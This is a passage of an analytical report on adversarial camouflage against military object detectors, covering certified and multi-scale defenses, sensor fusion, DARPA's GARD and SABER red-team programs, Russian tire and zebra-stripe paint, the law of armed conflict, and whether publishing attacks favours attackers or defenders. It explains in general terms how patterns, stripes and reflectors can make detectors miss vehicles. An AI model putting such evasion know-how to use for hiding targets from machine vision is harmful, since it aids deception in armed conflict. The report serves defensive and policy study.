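where |·| is the area, *m* \ *b* is the part of *m* outside the true box, and *T* is the share of the object that the final box must cover. Suppose a truck fills 1,000 pixels and the detector finds a 500-pixel box entirely on the truck. With τ = 0.6, the left side is 0.3. Any box that displaces the good one must therefore cover at least 30% of the truck, so the truck cannot disappear from the output.

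The proof covers one patch of a stated size, such as 2% of the image's pixels anywhere on the object or 1% anywhere far from it. The condition must hold for every permitted position. Checking it also requires knowing the object's true bounding box, so developers can report what share of a test collection they certified, but they can't guarantee that the detector will find an object in a new photograph.

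An earlier defense by Xiang and colleagues, *DetectorGuard* (2021), certified only about 30% of the objects in one collection of everyday photographs and 10% in another, even with a 1% patch far from the object. Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker certifies two to six times as many objects and loses about 1% of ordinary performance. But it needs much more computing. With 30 lines in each direction, the setting Zheng and colleagues used, the detector runs 121 times per image.

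Small vehicles are a harder problem. A typical object in the drone photographs that Van Etten used was about 34 pixels across. If a patch covers the middle 14 pixels of such a vehicle, a half-image without the patch contains a strip of the vehicle at most 10 pixels wide, which a detector will probably not recognise. *DetectorGuard* likewise certified more objects in classes where the objects were larger. The guarantee is therefore probably weakest for a roof patch seen from high up, the case that matters most to a surveillance drone.

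Certified defenses don't necessarily perform best in ordinary tests. Against one strong patch on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of 32 without a defense, 69 with the certified defense ObjectSeeker, and 87 with NutNet, which has no guarantee.

### Checking at several sizes

The remaining defenses use information that a single run of the detector doesn't provide. Zhang and colleagues recommend enlarging and shrinking each image and running separate detectors on the different sizes. They argue that a patch may work at one size but is very unlikely to work at all of them, so disagreement between the detectors can alert a human. Shrinking an image also imitates the view from a higher camera, and in their desert test the pattern stopped working before the Jeep became too small to find.

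This defense multiplies the computing by the number of sizes. The evidence for it comes mostly from patches computed without random changes of size. A patch computed to work across a wide range of sizes would be a harder test, although that requirement would also tend to weaken the patch.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Video gives a detector many chances to spot an object. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch that works in 99% of frames would still allow one detection every 3.3 seconds, but this holds only if errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

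To see how much this matters, suppose instead that the result stays the same for a run of frames and then gets a fresh 1% chance of detection. The run lengths here are invented:

| Length of each run | Average time between detections | Chance of no detection in a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, as RAND assumes | 3.3 seconds | Almost zero |
| A third of a second | 33 seconds | 16% |
| One second | 100 seconds | 55% |
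| Ten seconds | About 17 minutes | 94% |

The detector finds the vehicle in 1% of frames in every row, but the vehicle can stay hidden much longer when hits and misses come in runs. But a full second of detections in the same place is stronger evidence than one isolated detection, which a tracking program might discard as a false alarm. The defender can shorten the runs by flying around the vehicle, because a new angle gives the detector a new chance to find it.

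The 99% figure is an assumption, but it may be achievable against an unprepared detector. In the outdoor test by Wang and colleagues, printed sheets on car roofs lowered the original detector's average confidence to 0.01, so it must have missed nearly all the cars. After ordinary further training on images of the street, the detector's average confidence was 0.38 and varied widely, so it probably still found some of them. Video probably helps the defender a good deal, but 3.3 seconds is the best case under the stated success rate, and nobody has measured how long the runs last with a real patch.

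### Radar and retraining

A printed patch doesn't affect radar, but an attacker can interfere with radar in other ways. Zhang and colleagues simulated one of these for synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's path. They pasted public radar images of ten types of military vehicle into larger scenes and trained a detector to find and identify the vehicles. Then they added the bright echo of a corner reflector, a piece of folded metal about 30 centimetres wide.

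| Radar scenes | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining on scenes with reflectors restored almost all of the loss. The researchers conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, especially as the bright spot attracts attention. But they tested the retrained detector only in simulation, with the same kind of reflector in the same position as in training. They did not test larger reflectors, which might drown out the vehicle's echo completely, and retraining cannot recover an echo that the radar didn't record.

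The defenders in this simulation also knew what the attack looked like and could produce as many examples as they needed. If an opponent paints its trucks in a new pattern, such as stripes, an army has to notice that its detector is missing them and photograph them before it can retrain the detector. The army's speed in doing this and distributing the new model matters because the opponent can repaint.

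### Combining sensors

A vehicle needs a different countermeasure to hide from each type of sensor, such as a camera, a radar or a radio receiver. Zhang and colleagues therefore see sensor fusion, which combines the results from several sensors, as a strong defense, but they warn against using a simple majority vote. If a patch hides a truck from the camera and the truck's crew keeps radio silence, the system would miss the truck by two votes to one, even when the radar detects it clearly. Accepting a detection from any one sensor would solve this but would also let through every sensor's false alarms.

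Their example of poor fusion is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the crash.

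Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar approach for the military, in which the system keeps a running record of each object even if its label changes or one sensor misses it. If a patch fooled the camera for a few seconds, the system would still have a record of a truck that the radar had already found. The main cost is the extra sensors. A large surveillance aircraft can carry all three, but a cheap attack drone may have only a camera.

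## Have armed forces put this research to use?

Armed forces have clearly read the research on adversarial attacks, but there is much less evidence that any of them has used it in combat. Defence laboratories in several countries study the open literature, and two Pentagon programs have built on it. Russia has changed the appearance of its bombers and trucks during the war in Ukraine, apparently to confuse machine vision, though it may not have drawn on published papers.

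### Laboratories, universities and staff journals

The Dutch research organisation TNO has worked on adversarial attacks since at least its 2020 study of patches on military aircraft. Van Lier and colleagues later attacked detectors of military vehicles, using a framework that other researchers had already published. They limited the change in any pixel to 8 steps on a scale of 255 so that an operator wouldn't notice it.

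TNO says its aim is defensive and that it wants to help engineers design detectors that resist such attacks and tools that spot them. Most of the vehicles it chose are Soviet types that a Dutch detector would be looking for, which fits this aim.

Chinese researchers have published attacks on aerial detectors too. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), listed by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, describes patches that adapt to changes of scale. It reports that they cut average precision by up to 88% when the attacker knew the detector and up to 85% when the attacker didn't. It also reports that a patch outside the target can hide it, whereas the Dutch team found patches beside aircraft much weaker. The physical tests used scaled-down scenes.

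The Chinese study presents its patches as a way to evaluate detectors, but most of it is about making a stronger attack. The university has long worked for China's defence industry, but this is weak evidence of military use because the study appeared in an open international journal. Chinese military writers list changes to a vehicle's appearance among the ways to attack an opponent's data, though no public document seems to connect that doctrine with these patches.

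Some American work is more openly about hiding. The US Army Research Laboratory contributed to the image-editing camouflage described earlier, which is meant to hide vehicles from software and people. The US Naval Institute ran an article arguing that the navy must learn to hide from algorithms, using examples from published research such as altered stop signs and glasses that defeat facial recognition. The article shows that the idea has reached the officers who might use it, though an article in a professional journal isn't navy policy.

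### GARD

The clearest case of publication leading to military action is defensive. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program. DARPA illustrated the danger with a well-known attack in which changes to a stop sign made software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the first results had started a fast-growing field of research, in which attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target and increasingly got past defenses.

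GARD also gave a good deal back to that field. In 2021 DARPA described a public testbed called Armory, where researchers can test their defenses against known attacks under varying conditions. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the program as a way for academics to share code. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), GARD also used a public dataset of real photographs containing adversarial patches. The program's manager defended this openness in MeriTalk by comparing it to cryptography, where letting outsiders try to break a system has improved the technology.

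GARD aimed to improve defenses, but testing defenses requires attacks, so the program also helped maintain a public collection of working attack code that a rival's engineers could download.

By 2024 the program was winding down. DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that the program had built defenses against both added noise and attacks on physical objects, and had passed some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. In ClearanceJobs (2024), he said the office could customize the open-source tools for military needs. Neither account names a drone or surveillance system that uses them, so it isn't clear how much protection reached the field.

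### SABER

DARPA's next program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), pays for a red team, a group that plays the opponent and attacks American ground vehicles and drones in field exercises. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), DARPA told prospective contractors that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities but not in defense. The red team will share what it learns with the people who run the vehicles and drones, but making those systems more robust is outside the program.

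The attack tools may also be useful against an opponent's systems. When a prospective contractor asked about ways to attack an opponent's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that this was "certainly within scope". SABER's immediate purpose is to find faults in American systems, but the program is best described as serving both attack and defense. Its results are due to go to organisations including the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which looks for weaknesses in American equipment, and US Cyber Command, which also conducts offensive operations.

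*SABER*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, traces the program's subject to open research from 2014 onwards, including work on patches, poisoning and model theft. It notes that, more than ten years after the first papers, researchers had usually tested these attacks under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, and nobody had demonstrated them in practice in operational settings.

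The program covers more than printed patches. A slide from DARPA (2025) marks eight points where an opponent could attack a battlefield AI system, including the surroundings where the system collects training images, its sensors, its database and the finished model. One point covers both patches and backdoor triggers, which are signals that activate a fault planted during training. Contractors may also use hacking or electronic warfare to reach the AI.

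The exercises should answer some questions that published tests have left open. DARPA plans to give the red team four levels of access, which it calls white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. The drones are expected to carry both colour and thermal cameras, and the red team has to consider more than one sensor. DARPA will judge the team partly by whether its attacks worsen the human supervisor's decisions. The exercises will also include experiments with how noticeable the attacks are.

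But outsiders may never see SABER's findings. Taking part in its exercises requires a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, whereas GARD released its tools to the public. SABER can use all published research while adding little to it.

In any case, there may be few results yet. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the plan was four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, and then a similar stage with drones. The program was due to start in November 2025, so the drone stage would begin around December 2026. Kitware (2026), the software company leading the development of physical-world attacks for the program, announced its two-year, $4 million contract only in May 2026, so the schedule may have slipped.

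### Tires on Russian bombers

In August 2023, photographs showed Russian bombers with old tires laid across their wings and fuselages. Newdick (2026) recalls in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that the American defence news site TWZ was the first to suggest that Russia wanted to confuse Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones that use image matching. These weapons compare their camera images with a stored picture of the target. Image-matching software isn't necessarily an object detector, but tires could disrupt either kind of software by breaking up the wing's outline and surface.

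In September 2024, TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that the US military had confirmed this explanation for the tires, citing Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. Moore said at an event listed as CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* that with tires on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

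Moore's remark confirms less than the headline claims. It described an effect on vision models, during a discussion of AI and datasets, and doesn't establish why Russia put the tires there or whether any missile missed a bomber because of them. It does suggest that somebody had tried such pictures on several models. Moore also called the case a "classic unclassified example", so there may be others that the US military doesn't discuss in public.

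### Stripes on Russian trucks

According to UNITED24 Media, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported on 30 May 2026 that a Russian KamAZ truck had been painted in black and white stripes. More photographs soon followed on social media. Newdick describes two designs on KamAZ and Ural trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covers most of the truck, including the wheels and tires. Some of the dark areas may be the truck's ordinary dark green.

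Ukraine was then stepping up drone strikes on supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. One of the drones was the American-made Hornet. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, describes it as a polystyrene aircraft with a reported price of $6,000. Its software may flag a possible target, the operator selects one, and the drone carries out the attack by itself, so one person could supervise several drones. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology initiative, says a human authorizes every strike.

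Russian military bloggers and outside experts, not the Russian army, have linked the stripes to the Hornet. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a blogger who says the paint is meant to confuse the Hornet's guidance. It also quotes a Russian blogger who doubts the paint will affect modern algorithms at all. Still, the explanation is plausible, because it is hard to think of another reason to make a supply truck so conspicuous.

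### How stripes could work without a computer

A detector learns to associate colours, textures and shapes with a label. In pictures of Russian trucks, the obvious cues would include forest green paint and the letter Z. Stripes disrupt those colours and textures and add false edges, which makes the truck's outline harder to recognise. The truck then looks unlike the training images, and the detector's confidence score may fall below the threshold for reporting a match. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's database would certainly affect its detector.

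Military detectors may be especially vulnerable because their developers want narrow categories. De Cubber gives the example of a detector for military buses, which shouldn't label school buses as military. A detector trained to recognize only a narrow category of military trucks may also miss a military truck in unusual paint.

This requires no gradients or knowledge of the opponent's model. Published experiments also show that patterns not computed to fool a model can make objects much harder to detect, at least in image files. Random colours alone had this effect on cars in Woo and Lee's study and on drones in Quaranta's.

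Coarse stripes also have an advantage over finely detailed patterns. From a height of 100 metres, the drone camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated would record a 40-centimetre-wide stripe as about three pixels across, whereas their own decal would probably have done almost nothing at that height. From 300 metres the stripes would blend into grey, which might still be an unusual colour for a Russian truck.

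On the other hand, the effect of stripes depends on how varied the detector's training images were, because stripes don't exploit a weakness specific to that detector. The detector may also find the truck but mislabel it, as one of RAND's detectors did when it labeled the Jeep a building. An operator who sees a "building" label on something driving down a road would probably take a closer look.

### How they could fail

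A person can recognize a striped truck at once, more easily than a green one. Newdick therefore expects the paint to help only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. That may happen during a long automated search, or when one operator supervises several drones and looks only at what the software flags. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* says that Hornet operators can confirm or adjust the targets the onboard system suggests, so an operator may still target a truck that the software fails to flag.

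The stripes probably matter less once the operator has selected the truck. The blogger who named the Hornet thought they would disrupt the final phase of its flight, but Newdick thinks they are more likely meant for the search phase. That explanation seems better if the drone follows a stored image of the chosen target, because the image would already include the stripes. Their strong contrast might even make the truck easier to follow.

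Thermal cameras are another problem for the Russians, because a truck's engine gives off heat whatever colour the truck is painted. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, says the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, adds that much depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. A drone with only a daylight camera would be easier to deceive.

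Ukraine could also retrain the detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thinks this would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, and that Russia could then change the design and start the cycle again. He therefore expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", according to Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026).

Developers may not need thousands of new photographs, though. They could edit stripes onto the truck pictures they already have or render striped trucks on a computer, and ARMOR needed only a few hundred images to harden a car detector. Training on many invented designs might also prepare a detector for the next real one. Moore has warned that the defender's programmers could spend a great deal of time on a pattern and gain little once another replaces it. But the Russians' job is slower, because they have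 to repaint real trucks.

Retraining could even turn the stripes into a disadvantage. Almost nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so a drone could search for the pattern itself. Van Etten found the same weakness in adversarial patches.

No public report appears to have measured the stripes' effect. Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukraine is "continuously adapting", but wouldn't give specifics. Adapting could mean retraining, giving operators more to do or using different sensors. In July 2026, Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* still attributed the effect to likely gaps in training data and gave no detection rates. It also noted that people were still flying the drones remotely.

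Even the two armies would find it difficult to measure this fairly. They could compare how often striped and plain trucks get hit on the same roads, but drivers may paint the trucks that face the most danger, and crews may change their routes at the same time. The Ukrainians could get a clearer answer by running their detector on recorded video of both kinds of truck, but they would have little reason to publish the result.

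### Did the patterns come from research papers?

Nothing in the public record shows that the tires or the stripes came from published adversarial research, and their appearance doesn't suggest it either. Most computed patterns in the literature contain rings or irregular patches of colour that someone has to reproduce fairly accurately on the vehicle. The Russian trucks have simple designs that a soldier could paint by hand.

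The idea also has a much older source in dazzle camouflage, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917. Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that it was meant to make a ship's speed and heading hard to estimate so that a submarine would aim badly. The trucks' paint is presumably meant instead to keep software from recognizing them as trucks. But an officer who had seen pictures of the painted warships could easily have thought of trying stripes against a drone.

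Still, photographs can't rule out a connection with research. Someone may have tried several paint schemes on a public detector and kept the one with the lowest detection scores. This would be cheap and quick, and the result could be simple stripes. Published research may also have contributed the general idea that software can fail to recognize an object any person would recognize, but news coverage has spread that idea so widely that its influence would be almost impossible to trace.

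Better evidence that an army had used this research would be the same intricate pattern on many vehicles, a captured order that cites tests against a detector, or a pattern that works much better on one detector than random paint of the same colours. None of these has appeared so far. Russia's paint is evidence that an army thinks deceiving machine vision is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the army needed the published research.

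The public record is probably also biased toward defensive uses. Governments like to publicize research that protects their own systems, but an army with an adversarial pattern that works has good reason to keep it secret. Offensive use may therefore be more common than the record suggests.

### The law of armed conflict

Deceiving an enemy's sensors is usually legal. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) examines how the law of armed conflict applies to measures against military AI. No treaty specifically covers such measures, but the general rules permit ruses such as camouflage and false information. An expert manual on air and missile warfare lists false optical signals as an example of a permitted ruse. If a drone misses a truck painted to deceive it and hits a house, the side that launched the drone is normally responsible for the strike.

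Using an adversarial pattern can count as an "attack" in law if the pattern redirects violence instead of merely preventing it. An attacker has strict duties to check that the target is military, refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and take feasible precautions. Kwik proposes assigning these duties according to what the pattern's maker intends and can foresee.

| Intended effect on the opponent's system | Example | Is the maker of the pattern attacking? |
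|---|---|---|
| It fires on its own side | A drone mistakes its own army's tanks for enemy tanks | Yes |
| It fires on civilians | Patterned bags, handed out at a market, cause a gun turret to shoot villagers | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| It wastes fire on anything else | A drone sees tanks that aren't there | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| It ignores the maker's forces | Soldiers wear patches that hide them from the software | Normally no |
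| It makes more errors of any kind | A pattern lowers the software's accuracy | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |

The tires and stripes belong with the patterns that hide a force. Kwik mentions a broader reading of "attack" that could also include seriously damaging an opponent's military capacity. That reading would make little practical difference here, because hiding a truck adds little danger to civilians and the precautions would be easy to take.

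Patterns that produce false alarms are more contentious. Under the Oslo Manual, a non-binding set of rules that legal experts published in 2020, someone who foresees indiscriminate fire without intending it may breach a general duty of care but doesn't take on the duties of an attacker. Kwik would impose those duties whether the fire is intended or only foreseen, partly because the army using the AI often can't notice the pattern in time. This reasoning is stronger for a hidden alteration than for a brightly painted truck, which the other side can see and photograph.

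Even when a pattern isn't an attack, its maker must take constant care to spare civilians. Kwik says this would rule out a pattern that will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street. But the maker wouldn't have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, as an attacker must.

A pattern could also raise a separate legal problem by making software label soldiers as civilians or Red Cross staff. The law forbids misuse of the red cross emblem, and it forbids perfidy, which includes harming an enemy by pretending to have protected status. Kwik argues that the rule against perfidy concerns deceiving people, and that software merely runs its program. The case for calling this perfidy is stronger if the false label leads a human operator to call off a strike, or if the pattern's maker chose that label. A crew that paints stripes on its truck usually can't know what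 label a drone's software will give the truck.

A pattern might also make a drone's software mistakenly detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military building and cancel the strike. Kwik is inclined to think this isn't human shielding, since it puts no real civilians in danger, but accepts that there are reasonable arguments that it is.

The greater danger to civilians from striped trucks may come from how the opposing army responds to them. Russian military trucks share the roads with civilian traffic, and Marijan warns that a detector trained too aggressively on one pattern could flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. An army that treated every striped vehicle as hostile would also mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, and its opponent could exploit this by painting stripes on civilian trucks. Under Kwik's scheme, the opponent would then be responsible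 for an attack on civilians, but the army operating the drones would still have to check its targets. With the Hornet, the operator must make that check, and an operator supervising several drones will have less time for each target.

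## Does publishing an attack help attackers or defenders more?

Armed forces read the open research on adversarial attacks, but the public record doesn't show whether it has mattered more for attack or defense. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to reason about the question anyway, by comparing how much a published finding helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. For vision attacks, the attacker is the army that wants to hide its vehicles, and the defender is the army that runs the detector.

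Shevlane and Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, were responding to a dispute over OpenAI's text generator GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers can build such a model themselves, that defenders need to study it, and that secrecy doesn't work anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often hold for software flaws, but that AI researchers can't assume they hold for AI. They break the question of whether publication helps attackers or defenders more into factors that differ from field to field.

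### What an attacker gains

Publishing an attack adds less if a military would probably have known about it anyway. For vision attacks, a large military seems quite likely to have known. Engineers train detectors with the same kind of gradients that an attacker uses to compute a pattern, so any laboratory that trains detectors already has the main tool. The details take longer to work out. Researchers publishing openly took about eight years to get from altered image files in 2013 to printed sheets on real cars in 2021, and a single laboratory working in secret would probably have taken longer. An army without such a laboratory might still get the knowledge from an ally.

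Researchers sometimes also defend publishing an attack by saying that another group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because everyone in a field could make it at once. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question matters in a field with thousands of papers, where removing almost any one would have little effect.

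A published attack also helps only an army that can understand and apply it. Armies do read the papers, but a paper is rarely enough on its own. The attacker still has to guess the opponent's detector, camera and flying height, and then print or paint the pattern. Zhang and colleagues at RAND, though experts, reproduced many published attacks but not all of them, and they suspected that some papers showed only their best examples.

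Some knowledge meant for one side also helps the other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability, which is different from the transfer of a pattern from one model to another. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) provides a clear example, though with image classifiers and faint changes to whole image files. The researchers ran nine attacks against 163 target models, some ordinary and some hardened. One of the better attacks raised the error rate of hardened classifiers from 12% to 16% when computed on an ordinary substitute model, and to 29% when the substitute was also hardened. The hardened models came from a public collection that other researchers had built to measure progress in defense, so papers on defense can help attackers too.

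### What a defender gains

Defenders may also already know what a new paper reports. They learned of the threat from the first papers, and DARPA built its GARD program in response. Anyone who develops military detectors today presumably knows about it, so a new attack paper helps defenders mainly when it reveals a weakness that nobody has tested for. It can also prompt outsiders to look for a fix.

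How much this is worth depends on whether a good fix exists and what it costs to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields:

- A programmer can often repair a software flaw within weeks. The repair removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates.
- In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building.
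- Plans for a uranium centrifuge help someone make a bomb, but they don't help anyone build a better bunker.

Weaknesses in vision systems are harder to fix than software flaws but easier to fix than locks. An army can distribute a retrained detector in hours, without having to persuade millions of people to install it. But retraining doesn't completely remove the weakness, because the weakness comes from how detectors learn. Unlike plans for a centrifuge, a published attack directly helps defenders, because engineers can use it to test and train detectors.

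Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which a software update can't fix. That reason hardly applies to attacks on detectors, which exploit a weakness in the software. They expect the balance to vary between areas of AI research, and research on attacking detectors looks better for defenders than the areas they had in mind.

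### Armies in the middle

Publication helps most when a reader is capable enough to use a finding but not capable enough to have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the Goldilocks zone. The gain from publication can be written as a difference:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{use it if published}) - P(\text{discover and use it anyway})$$

Here *P* is a probability. With invented numbers, it might look like this for a method of computing camouflage:

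| Invented chances | Could use it if published | Would have discovered and used it anyway | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small militia | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| Mid-sized army | 70% | 15% | 55 points |
| Great power | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

A militia can't do much with a published attack, and a great power hardly needs it. Which readers benefit depends on what the researchers release. Working code helps less capable readers use the attack, while an insight that only a few people in the world could have had also helps very capable ones. Trained weights help readers who can't afford to train a model, though cost is a small obstacle here because a single graphics card is enough to compute an adversarial patch.

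Published attacks can help a mid-sized army attack even if it has no detectors of its own. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, describes a fictional force that defeats AI-controlled guns with a 3D printer and a talented technical team. This is probably harder than the story suggests, because the team would also need to know a good deal about the guns' software. If the army flies drones, publication can also help it defend them, because it might not have discovered the hardening methods on its own either.

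The framework covers only direct, intentional harm. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the wider effects of spreading a technology, and give military instability as an example. If two armies came to distrust their own surveillance, both might fear a surprise attack more, whichever had gained more from the papers. The framework also leaves out the general benefits of open science, so they don't offer it as a complete basis for deciding what to publish.

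### A built-in weakness

People who think publication favours attackers usually start from a point made in the 2025 Cipher Brief essay, that an attacker needs to find only one vulnerability while a defender has to protect against all of them. They add that the vulnerabilities are part of how these models work. Kwik writes that a model may cope with a heavy snowstorm and then fail because of a bumper sticker. Retraining the model on that sticker fixes that failure, but the model remains prone to similar ones. If both premises are right, every published method gives attackers a lasting supply of new patterns, while each fix deals with only some of them.

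There is also more research on attacks than on defenses. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, or 1.24 to 1. Among cited papers from three leading computer-vision conferences, the ratio was between about 5 to 1 and 17 to 1. Zhang thinks the incentives differ because an attack paper has to show only that one system fails once, perhaps under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defense to work on many models and against attackers who adapt.

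These ratios depend heavily on which reviews are chosen. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while a review of certified defenses cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Counting papers also doesn't show who uses them, because defenders need attack papers too. Youqian Zhang accepts that some fields must map threats before anyone can build good defenses, but doubts that this still explains the imbalance in well-studied areas. Companies also tend to keep their defenses private while academics publish attacks, which makes defense look weaker than it is. Armies have even more reason for secrecy, so the same bias probably affects any judgment based on open papers.

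A better reply to the asymmetry is that a truck has to stay hidden from every drone, in every pass and from every angle, while the detector needs to spot it only once. The asymmetry fits a burglar or a hacker, who needs to get in only once. How much this helps the defender depends on what the attacker wants. An army with one missile launcher to hide has to avoid every detection, but an army that sends a hundred supply trucks down a road may be satisfied if the detector misses half of them.

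### Known patterns and secret targets

The opposite view is that publication favours defenders, because they can train against attacks they have seen. Zhang and colleagues write that an adversarial attack works only once if the defender discovers it, since it is easy to train a model against a specific example. But an attack that hides things is hard to discover, and they say the time this takes is highly variable, depending on luck and how often people make spot checks. Publishing the pattern removes that delay, because defenders have the example before anyone puts it on a truck.

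This argument is convincing for finished patterns but weaker for methods. An attacker who has read the same paper will have some idea of what the defender has trained against, and will avoid the published pattern and compute a new one. The defense then has to work against patterns it wasn't trained on, and tests of this have had mixed results.

A paper also doesn't reveal the target. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who observed that armies don't publish the location of their minefields because they have little to learn from outsiders. An army can treat its detector similarly, following open research on attacks while keeping its own cameras, training images and software versions secret.

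Fenaux and colleagues calculated what a very small disclosure would cost. The defender reveals only whether the model is hardened. This table gives the error rates that one attack caused on a large public collection of photographs:

| Attacker's substitute | Against an ordinary model | Against a hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker does best by matching the defender's choice. If the defender openly uses a hardened model, the attacker also hardens the substitute and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can vary it. Let *p* be the share of the time that the defender uses an ordinary model. The attacker has no reason to prefer either substitute when

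$$58.16p + 30.01(1-p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1-p)$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two image collections, secrecy lowered the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 cases and made no difference in the other seven.

Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence of a general conflict between transparency and security. The effect is tiny, though, and an army would have to leave its detector unhardened about a fifth of the time to get it. An army probably loses very little by admitting that it hardens its detectors. It could lose much more by revealing details that help an attacker build a close substitute, such as the detector's exact version and training images.

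### Nets, static and other cheap methods

Publication may also matter less than either side assumes. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss whether researchers should publish, but one of their main findings is that attackers often have cheaper, more practical and more effective options than adversarial attacks. If a net or a coat of ordinary paint hides a truck just as well, papers on computed patterns make little difference to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about radar. An attacker who can transmit false signals into a radar image can fool both people and software, and so has no reason to settle for noise that fools only software.

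Only with sound did they compare cheap methods with a computed attack. They took recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and measured how often a program identified the speaker correctly:

| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Static and a lower sampling rate did more damage than the computed noise and required no knowledge of the program. But the comparison was unfair, because the researchers tested the noise on speaker identification, which it wasn't designed to disrupt. They had computed it to make a different kind of program write down the wrong words, and it could do that every time when fed in digitally. An attack computed for speaker identification might have done far better, and the researchers mention a newer one with much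 higher success rates.

RAND didn't test nets, ordinary paint or decoys in camera images, so its finding for those images rests mostly on the poor results of its patches in the desert. Those results aren't enough to show that the alternatives work better against a detector. Nets also suit a parked truck better than a moving one.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a study of face paint that defeats facial recognition, justifies publication with similar reasoning. It argues that criminals are not a strong concern because covering the face is usually simpler and gives better anonymity. The paint is useful mainly to people who want to make mass surveillance more expensive, for example at a legal protest. Soldiers hiding a truck are in a different position from criminals because they can already cover it legally, so they only have to consider what works best.

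The papers may help an attacker even if computed patterns turn out to be impractical. Their comparisons with random colours suggest that any unfamiliar paint, applied over a large enough area, is worth trying without computing a pattern. Defenders can use the same results by training with random patches, as ARMOR does, though nobody appears to have tested this on real military paint schemes.

### Who counts as a defender

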